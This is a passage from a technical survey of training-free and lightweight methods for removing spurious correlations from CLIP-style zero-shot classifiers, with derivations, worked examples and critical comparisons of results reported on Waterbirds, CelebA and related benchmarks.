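To reduce errors in the direction, they add a calibration term based on pairs of prompts that share a class but differ in the attribute, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". The class largely cancels when one embedding is subtracted from the other. With $n$ pairs, and $d_i$ for the difference between the two embeddings in pair $i$, the new matrix minimises

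$$\lVert P-P_0\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert Pd_i\rVert^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$P^*=P_0\Big(I+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_id_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

For a single pair with difference $d$, the inverse shrinks the component along $d$ by a factor of $1+\lambda\lVert d\rVert^2$. If the two prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.9, then $\lVert d\rVert^2=0.2$, and the default $\lambda=1000$ shrinks that component 201-fold.

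The calibration can't restore what $P_0$ removes. In the two-axis example with a 30° tilt, calibrating with a pair that differs only in background raises the score of the waterbird on land from 0.11 to 0.48, but raises the score of the waterbird on water only from 0.01 to 0.06.

The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in per cent.

| | Zero-shot | Projection only | With calibration |
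|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 39.6 / 77.3 | 48.1 / 83.6 | 74.0 / 78.7 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 75.9 / 82.3 | 61.4 / 86.4 | 82.2 / 84.4 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 45.3 / 84.4 | 61.4 / 86.4 | 68.8 / 84.5 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 72.8 / 87.6 | 71.1 / 87.0 | 76.1 / 86.2 |

Projection alone lowers worst-group accuracy on CelebA with both encoders, while the calibrated version improves on zero-shot classification in all four cases. Two of the projection results are identical, which may be a copying error. Calibration strength matters little within the range Chuang and colleagues tested. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, $\lambda=200$ already gives 71.8%.

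A badly worded attribute can make the classifier worse. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, Lu, Chai and Wang (2025) applied the calibrated projection to skin lesions from ISIC with BiomedCLIP, using the attribute prompts "There exists a color patch" and "There exists no color patch". Worst-group accuracy fell from 42.2% to 21.4%. The negation may explain the drop, as it also caused trouble when Pang and colleagues used "male" and "not male".

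Lu and colleagues also tested "ideal words", a simpler method that uses the same knowledge. It averages the embeddings of a class's prompts over the values of the attribute. In the two-axis example, if "waterbird on water" and "waterbird on land" lie at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), their average is (0.6, 0). In their Waterbirds tests with ViT-L/14, ideal words reached 64.2% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 58.6% for calibrated projection. With ResNet-50, it reached only 39.1%, compared with 64.8% for calibrated projection.

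### Directions from a language model

RoboShot, from Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, replaces the user's knowledge of the attribute with a language model's suggestions:

1. Ask a language model for the spurious differences between the classes. For Waterbirds, it may answer "water background" and "land background".
2. Subtract one answer's embedding from the other's and scale the result to length one. This is a harmful direction.
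3. Ask for the true characteristics of the classes, such as "short beak" and "long beak", and compute helpful directions in the same way.
4. Remove the harmful directions from the image embedding, and double its components along the helpful ones.

Adila and colleagues illustrate the effect of an imperfect suggestion. An image of a landbird over water has the embedding 0.7 water + 0.3 landbird, and the suggested harmful direction is 0.9 water + 0.1 landbird, about 6° away from pure water. Removing this direction leaves −0.02 water + 0.22 landbird. The landbird component shrinks by about a quarter, but the prediction changes from wrong to right.

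They also derive a bound on how much of a harmful concept remains. Suppose there are $k$ concepts and $m$ suggested directions, each with strength $\gamma$ on its intended concept and random errors of variance $\sigma^2$ on the others. If the concept's original coefficient is $\alpha$, its expected coefficient afterwards is at most

$$(k+m-2)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma^2}\,|\alpha|.$$

The errors in this model average to zero. If the embedding of every text about water also points slightly towards waterbirds, the errors no longer average to zero, so the bound doesn't apply.

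Using ChatGPT's suggestions and CLIP's ViT-L/14, RoboShot raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 27.3% to 45.2%, while average accuracy fell from 88.7% to 79.9%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.3% to 82.6% and average accuracy from 80.6% to 85.5%. Removing the harmful directions accounts for all of the gain on CelebA. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 35.8% with removal alone and 29.8% with boosting alone, compared with 45.2% with both.

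RoboShot can also reduce accuracy. With ALIGN, a vision-language model from Google, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 50.3% to 41.0% and average accuracy from 72.0% to 50.9%.

RoboShot's results also depend on the language model. Adila and colleagues tried Flan-T5, GPT-2 and LLaMA with the ViT-B/32 encoder on four datasets. RoboShot had higher worst-group accuracy than zero-shot classification in only six of the twelve cases, although they write that it still beats this baseline with weaker language models. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was between 32.4% and 39.9% with these models and 54.4% with ChatGPT. Waterbirds was already a well-known benchmark, so ChatGPT's training data may have included descriptions of its backgrounds, and a new dataset would be a harder test.

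### Directions from a search over words

Spurious Subspace Mining looks for the direction among words that match the training images. Ishizaki, Yamagami and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Calibration Approach to Knowledge-free Group Robust Classification*, describe it in four steps:

1. Collect a few dozen to 200 words, either keywords from automatic captions of the training images or Wikipedia nouns whose embeddings are similar to the images.
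2. Write each word's embedding as a combination of as few other words as possible. Words that help to reconstruct one another form a cluster, and each cluster spans a subspace $S_j$.
3. Choose the subspace closest to the class embeddings. With $c_i$ for the $C$ class embeddings and $\Pi_j$ for the projection onto $S_j$, this is

$$S^*=\arg\min_{S_j}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i}\lVert c_i-\Pi_jc_i\rVert^2.$$

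4. Remove $S^*$ from the class embeddings with the calibrated projection of Chuang and colleagues.

With ViT-L/14, caption keywords raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 44.2% to 79.4%, while average accuracy fell from 90.4% to 88.5%. On CelebA, the Wikipedia nouns worked better, raising worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 85.1% and lowering average accuracy from 87.7% to 85.6%. The calibration term changed worst-group accuracy by less than three points in either direction, perhaps because a whole cluster of words already covers the attribute better than one or two prompts do.

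The third step is the weak point because its formula doesn't distinguish words for spurious attributes from words for core features, such as "duck" or "beak". Both should lie near the class embeddings, and removing a cluster of bird words would remove information the classifier needs. The formula also favours large clusters, because adding a word to a subspace can never move the subspace further from the class embeddings.

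Ishizaki and colleagues used 40 caption keywords and two clusters on Waterbirds, but 200 keywords and seven clusters on CelebA, and don't explain how they chose these numbers. They describe the method as somewhat sensitive to both settings, which is a problem for a developer without group labels.

### Translating image embeddings

Projection subtracts a different amount from each image, depending on the image's own component along $v$. Lu and colleagues instead subtract the same vector from every image that shares a value of the attribute. In their method, TIE, $v_a$ is the embedding of a text for attribute value $a$, scaled to length one, and $\lambda_a$ is the mean of $h\cdot v_a$ over all images $h$ with that value. The new embedding is

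$$h\leftarrow h-\lambda_a v_a.$$

Let $\mu_{y,a}$ be the mean embedding of the images with class $y=\pm1$ and attribute $a$. Under a simple Gaussian model, their Theorem 1 gives $-\tfrac12(\mu_{1,a}+\mu_{-1,a})$ as the best shift, which places the two classes symmetrically on either side of zero. In that model, the shift points exactly opposite to the spurious feature.

Translation is less sensitive to a tilted direction because it moves all the land images together, which preserves the difference between waterbirds and landbirds on land. In the two-axis example with a 30° tilt and equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds on land, the waterbird on land scores 0.41 for "waterbird" after translation, and a landbird on land scores 0.31 for "landbird". After projection, the corresponding scores are 0.11 and 0.01.

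Lu and colleagues conclude from a theoretical comparison that projection is better only when the spurious direction is almost exactly right. However, their formula for projection contains an error. With a perfect direction, projection leaves only the core feature, so the weight that the class text gives to this feature can't affect accuracy, but in their formula it does. The calculation below corrects the error for spurious and core features that equal ±1 plus noise of variance one, and a class text that weights them equally.

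| Tilt | Worst-group accuracy, projection (%) | Worst-group accuracy, translation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 84 | 76 |
| 27° | 67 | 71 |
| 39° | 56 | 74 |

Projection is better than translation up to a tilt of about 22°. Translation loses accuracy at small tilts because it does not remove the variation in background within each group.

TIE requires each image's attribute value. A second version, TIE*, predicts it with CLIP's zero-shot classification. TIE* needs no labelled images, but the user must still describe every value of the attribute, and estimating $\lambda_a$ requires unlabelled images. The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in per cent. The attribute is a colour patch in ISIC and the patient's gender in COVID-19, a set of chest X-rays.

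| | Zero-shot | TIE | TIE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 35.4 / 80.6 | 53.0 / 83.6 | 34.1 / 81.2 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 31.9 / 83.7 | 78.8 / 84.1 | 61.6 / 79.0 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 69.7 / 81.6 | 75.3 / 81.7 | 75.3 / 81.7 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 73.4 / 81.2 | 84.6 / 86.2 | 82.0 / 84.3 |
| ISIC, BiomedCLIP | 42.2 / 70.2 | 65.9 / 69.9 | 61.1 / 71.7 |
| COVID-19, BiomedCLIP | 44.8 / 61.8 | 52.2 / 62.5 | 50.2 / 61.1 |

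TIE* nearly matches TIE on CelebA, where CLIP recognises gender very well, but does much worse than TIE on Waterbirds. When CLIP guesses the spurious attribute wrong, TIE* moves the image in the wrong direction. In the two-axis example, if CLIP mistakes the land behind the waterbird for water, translation moves the image from (0.6, −0.8) to (0.6, −1.6), and its score for "waterbird" falls from −0.28 to −0.92.

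The wording of the attribute prompts also has a large effect. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, TIE*'s worst-group accuracy ranged from 45.9% with general words such as "fluid" and "ground" to 65.3% with lists of specific places such as "lake" and "farmland".

### Neutralising the background in the image

A user who can't name the spurious attribute may still be able to name the object. Wu and Cai (2025), in *SegDebias*, make use of this by editing the image before CLIP classifies it. An object detector finds the bird, and a segmentation model traces its outline. The method then adjusts the pixels outside the outline until the background alone is almost equally similar to every class text. If $z(\delta)$ is the embedding of the background after a change $\delta$ to its pixels, and $t_i$ are the class texts, the method minimises

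$$\sum_{i<j}\big[\cos(z(\delta),t_i)-\cos(z(\delta),t_j)\big]^2.$$

Finally, it puts the bird back and classifies the whole image.

With ViT-L/14, SegDebias raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 45.3% zero-shot to 71.6%, and average accuracy from 84.4% to 88.2%. On CelebA, where the named region is the hair, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.8% to 81.6%, but average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.1%. The worst-group gains on Waterbirds were smaller with ViT-B/16 (from 25.8% to 36.4%) and ViT-B/32 (from 41.5% to 50.2%), and average accuracy fell with both encoders.

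Simply masking the background gave only 56.5%. A blank area isn't necessarily neutral for CLIP, because its embedding may still be closer to one class text than to the other. Rubinstein and colleagues did far better with plain grey backgrounds, but they also enlarged the bird.

SegDebias can't remove an attribute that lies on the object itself. For example, it keeps all of the hair, and a hairstyle can indicate gender. It also needs an accurate outline and a class that occupies one region of the image. A background that is neutral on its own may not be neutral next to the bird, because a vision transformer combines information from all parts of an image.

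### Choosing a prompt for each image

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spuriousness-Aware Guided Prompt Exploration for Mitigating Multimodal Bias*, change neither the embeddings nor the image. They start from 80 general prompt templates and choose one for each image. Their method is also called SAGE, but it is unrelated to the image-generating SAGE of Luo and colleagues. If $t_i^{(j)}$ is the embedding of class $i$ in template $j$, the template's separation score for an image $x$ is

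$$\sigma_j(x)=\max_i\cos\big(x,t_i^{(j)}\big)-\min_i\cos\big(x,t_i^{(j)}\big).$$

The method uses the template with the highest score and needs only the class names and the templates. The table compares it with the basic zero-shot classifier, the average of all 80 templates and a random template. It gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in per cent.

| | Zero-shot | All templates | Random template | Highest separation |
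|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 41.0 / 88.7 | 48.4 / 92.7 | 45.8 / 87.3 | 41.3 / 91.5 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 27.6 / 88.6 | 33.3 / 93.2 | 39.6 / 92.1 | 47.8 / 90.2 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 75.2 / 81.6 | 70.5 / 79.1 | 68.1 / 75.3 | 77.5 / 82.2 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 74.0 / 80.5 | 75.5 / 82.0 | 80.4 / 82.8 | 83.9 / 85.7 |

The selection helps in three of these cases, but on Waterbirds with ResNet-50 a random template does better. A high separation score shows that the classifier is confident, but that confidence may come from the background. Suppose one template places the class texts on the bird axis, at (±1, 0), and another places them on the background axis, at (0, ±1). For the waterbird on land, the bird template has a separation of 1.2 and the background template 1.6, so the method chooses the background template and misclassifies the image.

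The theory of Ye and colleagues doesn't resolve this. Their proof that bias causes errors assumes that the correct class gets a probability near zero, which implies a large separation, but they then argue that biased prompts produce a small separation. They find that templates with higher separation tend to have higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but they don't report this correlation for Waterbirds.

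### Switching off attention heads and autoencoder features

A user can also edit the components that make up an image embedding. In a vision transformer, each attention head adds a vector to the output. Apart from a final rescaling, the embedding is $u=r+\sum_h c_h$, where $c_h$ is the contribution of head $h$ and $r$ is everything else. The score for a class text $w$ therefore splits into $w\cdot r+\sum_h w\cdot c_h$. To switch off a head, the user replaces $c_h$ with its mean over many images, so that it no longer varies with the background.

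Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, matched the outputs of CLIP's attention heads to texts. They found heads that specialise in properties such as location or shape, and used this to remove spurious features. The user has to recognise which heads respond to the spurious attribute. If such a head also responds to the bird being classified, removing its output discards that information too, and other heads may still encode the background.

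A sparse autoencoder decomposes an embedding more finely, as $u\approx b+\sum_k f_k(u)\,d_k$, where only a few of the activations $f_k$ are above zero for any one image. Subtracting $f_k(u)\,d_k$ switches off feature $k$. Unlike projection, this changes only the embeddings of images in which the feature is active.

Switching off an autoencoder feature can also preserve core information that projection would lose. Suppose the directions for "bird" and "land" are 60° apart, and an image's embedding is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Projecting out "land" shortens the bird part from 0.6 to 0.52, while switching off the "land" feature leaves it at 0.6. This works only if the autoencoder has divided the embedding correctly between the two features.

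The user has to suspect the background in advance to know which features to switch off, as with the concepts that Zhao and colleagues removed from CLIP's embeddings. A large dictionary may also split one background into several features, such as "lake", "beach" and "waves". If the user switched off only one of them, the classifier could still use the others.

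## How far the reported scores can be compared

Published scores depend on the method, the model it corrects, the labels it uses and who ran the experiment. The table lists the main families of methods, grouped by model, with worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in per cent. The scores come from the paper that introduced each method, except for GroupDRO, which You and colleagues ran on CLIP. A dash marks a missing entry.

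| Model | Method | Spurious attribute | Training labels | Group labels in validation | Trained parameters | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | GroupDRO | Labelled | Class and group | Yes | 14.7 million | 75.1 / 83.8 | 84.1 / 89.5 |
| | Contrastive adapter | Unknown | Class | Yes | 263,424 | 83.7 / 89.4 | 90.0 / 90.7 |
| | CFR | Unknown | Class | Yes | 14.7 million | 76.9 / 77.6 | 73.7 / 81.1 |
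| | PPA | Unknown | Class | Yes | 4,096 | 84.3 / 88.3 | 91.1 / 92.1 |
| | Debiased prompt tuning | Named by user | Class | No | Under 4,096 | 81.2 / – | 90.0 / – |
| | Calibrated projection | Named by user | None | Not needed | None | 74.0 / 78.7 | 82.2 / 84.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Contrastive adapter | Unknown | Class | Yes | 197,632 | 86.9 / 96.2 | 84.6 / 90.4 |
| | CFR | Unknown | Class | Yes | 786,432 | 88.2 / 96.8 | 84.8 / 87.8 |
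| | PPA | Unknown | Class | Yes | 3,072 | 87.2 / 94.6 | 90.4 / 91.0 |
| | Debiased prompt tuning | Named by user | Class | No | Under 4,096 | 86.5 / – | 88.4 / – |
| | Calibrated projection | Named by user | None | Not needed | None | 68.8 / 84.5 | 76.1 / 86.2 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | JTT | Unknown | Class | Yes | Whole network | 86.7 / 93.3 | 81.1 / 88.0 |
| | DISC | Concepts chosen by a person | Class (plus extra weight for the minority group on Waterbirds) | – | Whole network | 88.7 / 93.8 | – |
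| | CoBalT | Unknown | Class | No | Whole network | 89.0 / – | 89.2 / – |
| | CHORD | Unknown | Class | No | Whole network | 93.1 / – | 89.1 / – |

Only rows with the same model are comparable. JTT reaches 86.7% on Waterbirds with a fully trained ImageNet ResNet-50, but only 61.7% when You et al. applied it to CLIP's ResNet-50. Even the ViT-L/14 rows don't quite match, because CFR uses the version for 336-pixel images.

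The projection head of CLIP's ResNet-50 is an attention layer with three matrices of 2,048 × 2,048 numbers and one of 2,048 × 1,024, which gives about 14.7 million weights. That is 56 times as many as a contrastive adapter has, so CFR is lightweight only with the vision transformer.

With ResNet-50, calibrated projection beats CFR by 8.5 points on CelebA without using any training images, though the user has to name gender as the spurious attribute. With ViT-L/14, debiased prompt tuning comes within two points of the best score on both datasets. It uses no group labels for validation, but it also needs the attribute's name. Every trained CLIP method in the table needs at least one of the two. CoBalT and CHORD need neither, but their scores are for a different model.

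### The same method in different papers

You et al. ran contrastive adapters themselves. The table compares their results for contrastive adapters and ordinary training (ERM) with those of Zhang and Ré.

| | Adapter, original | Adapter, rerun | ERM, Zhang and Ré's run | ERM, You and colleagues' run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 83.7 / 89.4 | 69.9 / 70.5 | 7.9 / 93.5 | 45.6 / 94.1 |
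| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 90.0 / 90.7 | 64.0 / 90.2 | 11.9 / 94.7 | 52.8 / 93.9 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 86.9 / 96.2 | 86.1 / 95.5 | 65.9 / 97.6 | 57.9 / 97.6 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 84.6 / 90.4 | 76.1 / 93.1 | 28.3 / 94.7 | 23.3 / 94.3 |

Whether CFR or the adapters look better depends on which adapter scores are used. With ResNet-50, CFR beats the adapters' rerun scores by 7.0 points on Waterbirds and 9.7 on CelebA, but trails their original scores by 6.8 and 16.3 points.

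With ResNet-50, the two ERM baselines differ by about 40 points in worst-group accuracy, but their average accuracies are within one point of each other. The disagreement between the two papers is therefore not visible from the averages alone.

Zhu and colleagues compare PPA with scores from both Zhang and Ré and the rerun by You and colleagues. Their linear-probe scores match Zhang and Ré's on Waterbirds and CelebA, and their scores for JTT, AFR and Correct-N-Contrast match the rerun's. For contrastive adapters, they use the original scores on Waterbirds and CelebA but the rerun's score on MetaShift, which Zhang and Ré didn't test. PPA therefore leads the adapters by 0.6 points on Waterbirds and 12.9 on MetaShift. The Waterbirds lead would have been 14.4 points if they had used the rerun's score there too.

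They also call CFR the previous state of the art and report a lead of 7.4 points over it on Waterbirds, although their table lists higher scores for contrastive adapters than for CFR.

### Likely causes

The learning rate is a plausible cause of the adapters' poor results in the rerun. You et al. used a rate of $10^{-5}$ for every method, whereas Zhang and Ré used $10^{-3}$. An adapter has to learn its transformation from random weights, while a projection head starts from CLIP's trained weights. A rate that works for the head could therefore leave an adapter far from converged after 100 epochs.

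You et al.'s rerun of contrastive adapters may not have trained an adapter. They write that their experiments, including the baselines, train only the projection layer, and their table of settings has no entry for contrastive adapters. They may also have guessed the groups differently, since Zhang and Ré used clusters instead of zero-shot errors on these two datasets.

The number of positives and negatives is a less likely cause. Zhang and Ré used 2,048 of each, but one positive and one negative per anchor still gave a large improvement over zero-shot classification.

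The two ERM baselines train different parts of the model. Zhang and Ré's linear probe learns new class weights, while You and colleagues' version adjusts the projection head. Zhang and Ré's 7.9% on Waterbirds looks unusually low for a linear probe, since Zhu and colleagues obtained between 56.8% and 66.5% with three other CLIP encoders. Zhang and Ré tried three learning rates and used the largest on all nine datasets, so an even larger one might have worked better. Zhu and colleagues start their linear layers from the class embeddings, which could also have raised their scores.

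Even zero-shot scores vary widely, although they involve no training. The next table gives the lowest and highest worst-group accuracy (%) among six papers that tested ResNet-50 and eight that tested ViT-L/14.

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 35.4 | 54.2 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 55.0 | 75.9 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 25.7 | 45.3 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 27.0 | 82.9 |

Zhu and colleagues report the 27.0%, while Zhang and Ré report 62.1% for the same encoder. Their prompts for blond people are nearly the same ("a photo of a celebrity with blond hair"), so the difference may come from the prompt for the other class, which Zhu and colleagues call "non-blond hair". CLIP often handles negation badly, as it did with "male" and "not male".

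Average accuracy differs in the opposite direction, with Zhu and colleagues reporting 85.9% and Zhang and Ré reporting 71.9%. A classifier that always predicted "not blond" would get about 85%, so Zhu and colleagues' prompts probably shift predictions towards "not blond".

The effect of a prompt also depends on the encoder. On Waterbirds, Zhu and colleagues use "a type of bird, a photo of a {class}", while Zhang and Ré use "This is a picture of a {class}". Zhu and colleagues' zero-shot worst-group accuracy is 17.6 points higher than Zhang and Ré's with ResNet-50, but only 0.8 points higher with ViT-L/14. An improvement over zero-shot classification is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the baseline's prompts.

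### When a lead is too small to matter

The worst groups in the test sets are small. Waterbirds has 642 test images of waterbirds on land, CelebA has 180 of blond men and MetaShift has 65 of outdoor cats. If a classifier gets a share $p$ of $n$ images right, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For PPA with ResNet-50, this is about 1.4 points on Waterbirds, 2.1 on CelebA and 3.6 on MetaShift. Two methods tested on the same images share some of this error, so the difference between their scores can be more precise than either score.

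PPA's 0.6-point lead over contrastive adapters on Waterbirds amounts to about four images and is smaller than the 0.7-point standard deviation across the adapters' three training runs. Results from several encoders give better evidence. The table combines the two papers' Waterbirds scores.

| Encoder | Contrastive adapter | PPA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.7 / 89.4 | 84.3 / 88.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 82.0 / 86.0 | 83.6 / 89.7 |
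| ViT-B/32 | 80.7 / 84.2 | 83.5 / 89.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 83.1 / 90.9 | 84.4 / 89.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 86.9 / 96.2 | 87.2 / 94.6 |

PPA is ahead on the worst group with all five encoders, by 1.3 points on average. A small advantage is therefore plausible, but it may depend on tuning. With the offset strength $\tau$ fixed at 1, PPA scores 82.7% with ResNet-50, one point below the adapter. Zhu and colleagues write that this version is still state of the art, but their Waterbirds figures don't support that.

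A large lead over a weak baseline can also be misleading. Zhang and Ré list published results for two methods that balance only the classes and don't infer groups. With a fully trained ResNet-50, drawing each class equally often gave worst-group accuracies of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 82.9% on CelebA. Discarding images from the larger class gave 82.4% and 79.9%. JTT, which infers groups, reached 86.7% and 81.1%.

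The ERM baselines in the CLIP papers don't balance the classes, so part of each method's gain over ERM may come from balancing the classes. Comparisons that change one component in the same code avoid this problem. For example, when Zhu and colleagues removed the projection from PPA but kept the offsets, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ResNet-50 fell by only 2.7 points. PPA leads JTT by 22.6 points in their main table, but much of that gap could come from differences in tuning and in the layer trained.

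### Group labels in the validation set

Contrastive adapters, CFR and PPA don't use group labels in training, but the researchers who tested them used such labels to select the final model. Let $\lambda$ stand for all the choices that can vary, including the training epoch, and let $\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_g$ be the accuracy on group $g$ of the validation set. The selected model is

$$f_{\hat\lambda},\qquad \hat\lambda=\arg\max_{\lambda}\,\min_g\,\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_g(f_\lambda).$$

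PPA has up to 500 candidate models per dataset, from five values of $\tau$ and 100 epochs. Contrastive adapters have 18 combinations of settings, from three learning rates, three values of weight decay and two ways of guessing the groups, and each combination has many epochs to choose from.

Choosing models by average accuracy would often give a different result from choosing by worst-group accuracy. With ResNet-50 on CelebA, a linear probe averages 94.7% and PPA 92.1%, so a developer without group labels would pick the probe, even though its worst-group accuracy is 11.9%. On MetaShift, the developer would pick PPA, whose average is slightly higher.

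Published results for model selection without group labels are available for two methods. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with one column per selection criterion.

| | True groups | Average accuracy | Discovered groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds | 86.7 | 62.5 | – |
| JTT, CelebA | 81.1 | 40.6 | – |
| CoBalT, Waterbirds | – | 90.6 | 89.0 |
| CoBalT, CelebA | – | 81.1 | 89.2 |

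JTT loses 24.2 points on Waterbirds and 40.5 on CelebA when its settings are chosen by average accuracy. CoBalT does much better with the same criterion, perhaps because fewer choices depend on it. JTT's settings include the weight on the flagged images, so choosing by average accuracy can favour a weak correction. CoBalT always trains its classifier on rebalanced data and uses the criterion only to decide when to stop training.

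This suggests that developers without group labels could fix the strength of the correction in advance and use validation data only to decide when to stop training. PPA suits this approach because it has a theoretical default of $\tau=1$, which lowers its worst-group accuracy by at most 1.6 points. However, Zhu and colleagues still used group labels to choose the epoch in that test.

A developer could also select models by accuracy on the worst pseudo-group, as CoBalT does with its discovered concepts. But a group missing from the pseudo-groups would then go undetected in both training and selection.

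Even true group labels are of limited use if the validation set contains few minority images. The Waterbirds validation set avoids this problem by including about 130 images of waterbirds on land. If its 1,200 images had the same proportions as the training set, only 14 would show waterbirds on land. Each image would then change the group's accuracy by seven points, and an accuracy of 85% would have a standard error of almost ten points. Choosing the best of several hundred candidates from such scores would depend largely on luck.

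### A reproducibility study under harder conditions

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, reimplemented five correction methods and tested them with little data and extremely strong spurious correlations. The validation data had the same correlations, so few minority images were available for tuning. Delzer and Bender argue that earlier studies made tuning artificially easy by validating on data with plenty of minority examples.

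| Method | What it changes | Group labels |
|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | Gives priority to the worst group in the loss | Required |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on balanced data | Required |
| P-ClArC | Projects the spurious direction out of the features | Required |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to the spurious direction | Required |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) | Adds edited images to the training data | Not required |

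The last three methods build on techniques for explaining a model's decisions. CFKD, for instance, starts from counterfactuals, which are images changed just enough to reverse the model's prediction. If adding water behind a landbird makes the model predict "waterbird", CFKD can add the edited image to the training set with the label "landbird". A person or another model still has to check whether the edit changed the true class.

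Delzer and Bender used artificial and real images and varied how complex the core and spurious features were. They made two versions of each dataset, one with the spurious attribute distributed symmetrically across the classes and one with it distributed asymmetrically. They ran each method that needs group labels twice, first with true labels and then with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy computes a heat map of the regions that influenced each prediction and clusters the maps. All images in a cluster then receive the same group label.

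CFKD improved generalisation most consistently, and the explanation-based methods generally outperformed GroupDRO and deep feature reweighting. SpRAy struggled with complex features and very small groups, so the need for group labels was a serious obstacle for the other four methods. Delzer and Bender also found that model selection and tuning became unreliable because the validation data contained so few minority images.

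The ranking calls for some caution. Bender also led the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, so the study isn't an independent test of its top method. GroupDRO normally trains a model from the start, but to make the methods comparable, Delzer and Bender used it to correct an already biased model.

The five methods don't include contrastive adapters, CFR, PPA or DISC, so the ranking isn't direct evidence about them. The finding about validation data is more widely relevant, because all three CLIP methods rely on group labels for selection. Delzer and Bender also write that SpRAy has no broadly suitable alternative apart from manual annotation. They didn't test group labels taken from JTT's or PPA's flags, or CLIP's zero-shot attribute labels, which work well when someone can name the attribute.

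### Several spurious attributes at once

Removing one spurious attribute can make a classifier depend more on another. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that found this effect, and a simple calculation shows how it can arise.

Suppose a classifier has to tell city cars from country cars. The car's appearance matches the class in 90% of images, or odds of 9 to 1, while the background and a nearby object each match it in 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. If the three clues are independent within each class, the best classifier multiplies their odds.

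In an image of a city car on a city street next to a cow, the street and the cow cancel out as evidence, so the car's appearance decides the class correctly at odds of 9 to 1. If a method removes the background's influence perfectly, the cow still counts against the correct answer, so the odds become 9 to 19 and the classifier gets the image wrong. The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent.

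| Images with | All three clues | Background removed |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual background | 85.5 | 95.0 |
| An unusual nearby object | 85.5 | 0.0 |

A benchmark that defined groups only by background would show a gain of 9.5 points but not the collapse in the other row. Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift each define their groups by a single attribute, so none of them could show such a collapse.

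Li and colleagues also point out that the annotated attribute may not be the one a model uses, since that can depend on the model's architecture or even its random starting weights. In their speech experiment on CREMA-D, GroupDRO models trained with labels for a single grouping did little or no better than ERM on average across all five groupings, although these models hadn't been tuned. CHORD, which doesn't target a particular attribute, beat ERM by 7.4 points.

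CoBalT's 80.0% on UrbanCars also shows that a label-free method can handle two attributes, but neither result comes from a corrected CLIP model. The closest test on CLIP is CheXpert, whose groups combine race and gender. With ResNet-50, You and colleagues obtained worst-group accuracies between 42.8% and 45.9% for AFR, JTT, Correct-N-Contrast and contrastive adapters, up from 18.5% for ERM. Average accuracy fell from 90.0% to between 57.5% and 59.4%. Such similar results suggest that all four methods mainly corrected the nine-to-one class imbalance. The test can't show whether they reduced reliance on race, gender or both.

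With more attributes, the rarest combinations soon have too few images to measure. Waterbirds has 1,113 training images of waterbirds, and 5% of them break the correlation with the background. If a second attribute had the same share of exceptions, independently of the first, only about three images would break both correlations. With a third such attribute, the expected number of images breaking all three would be 0.14, so the training set would most likely contain none.
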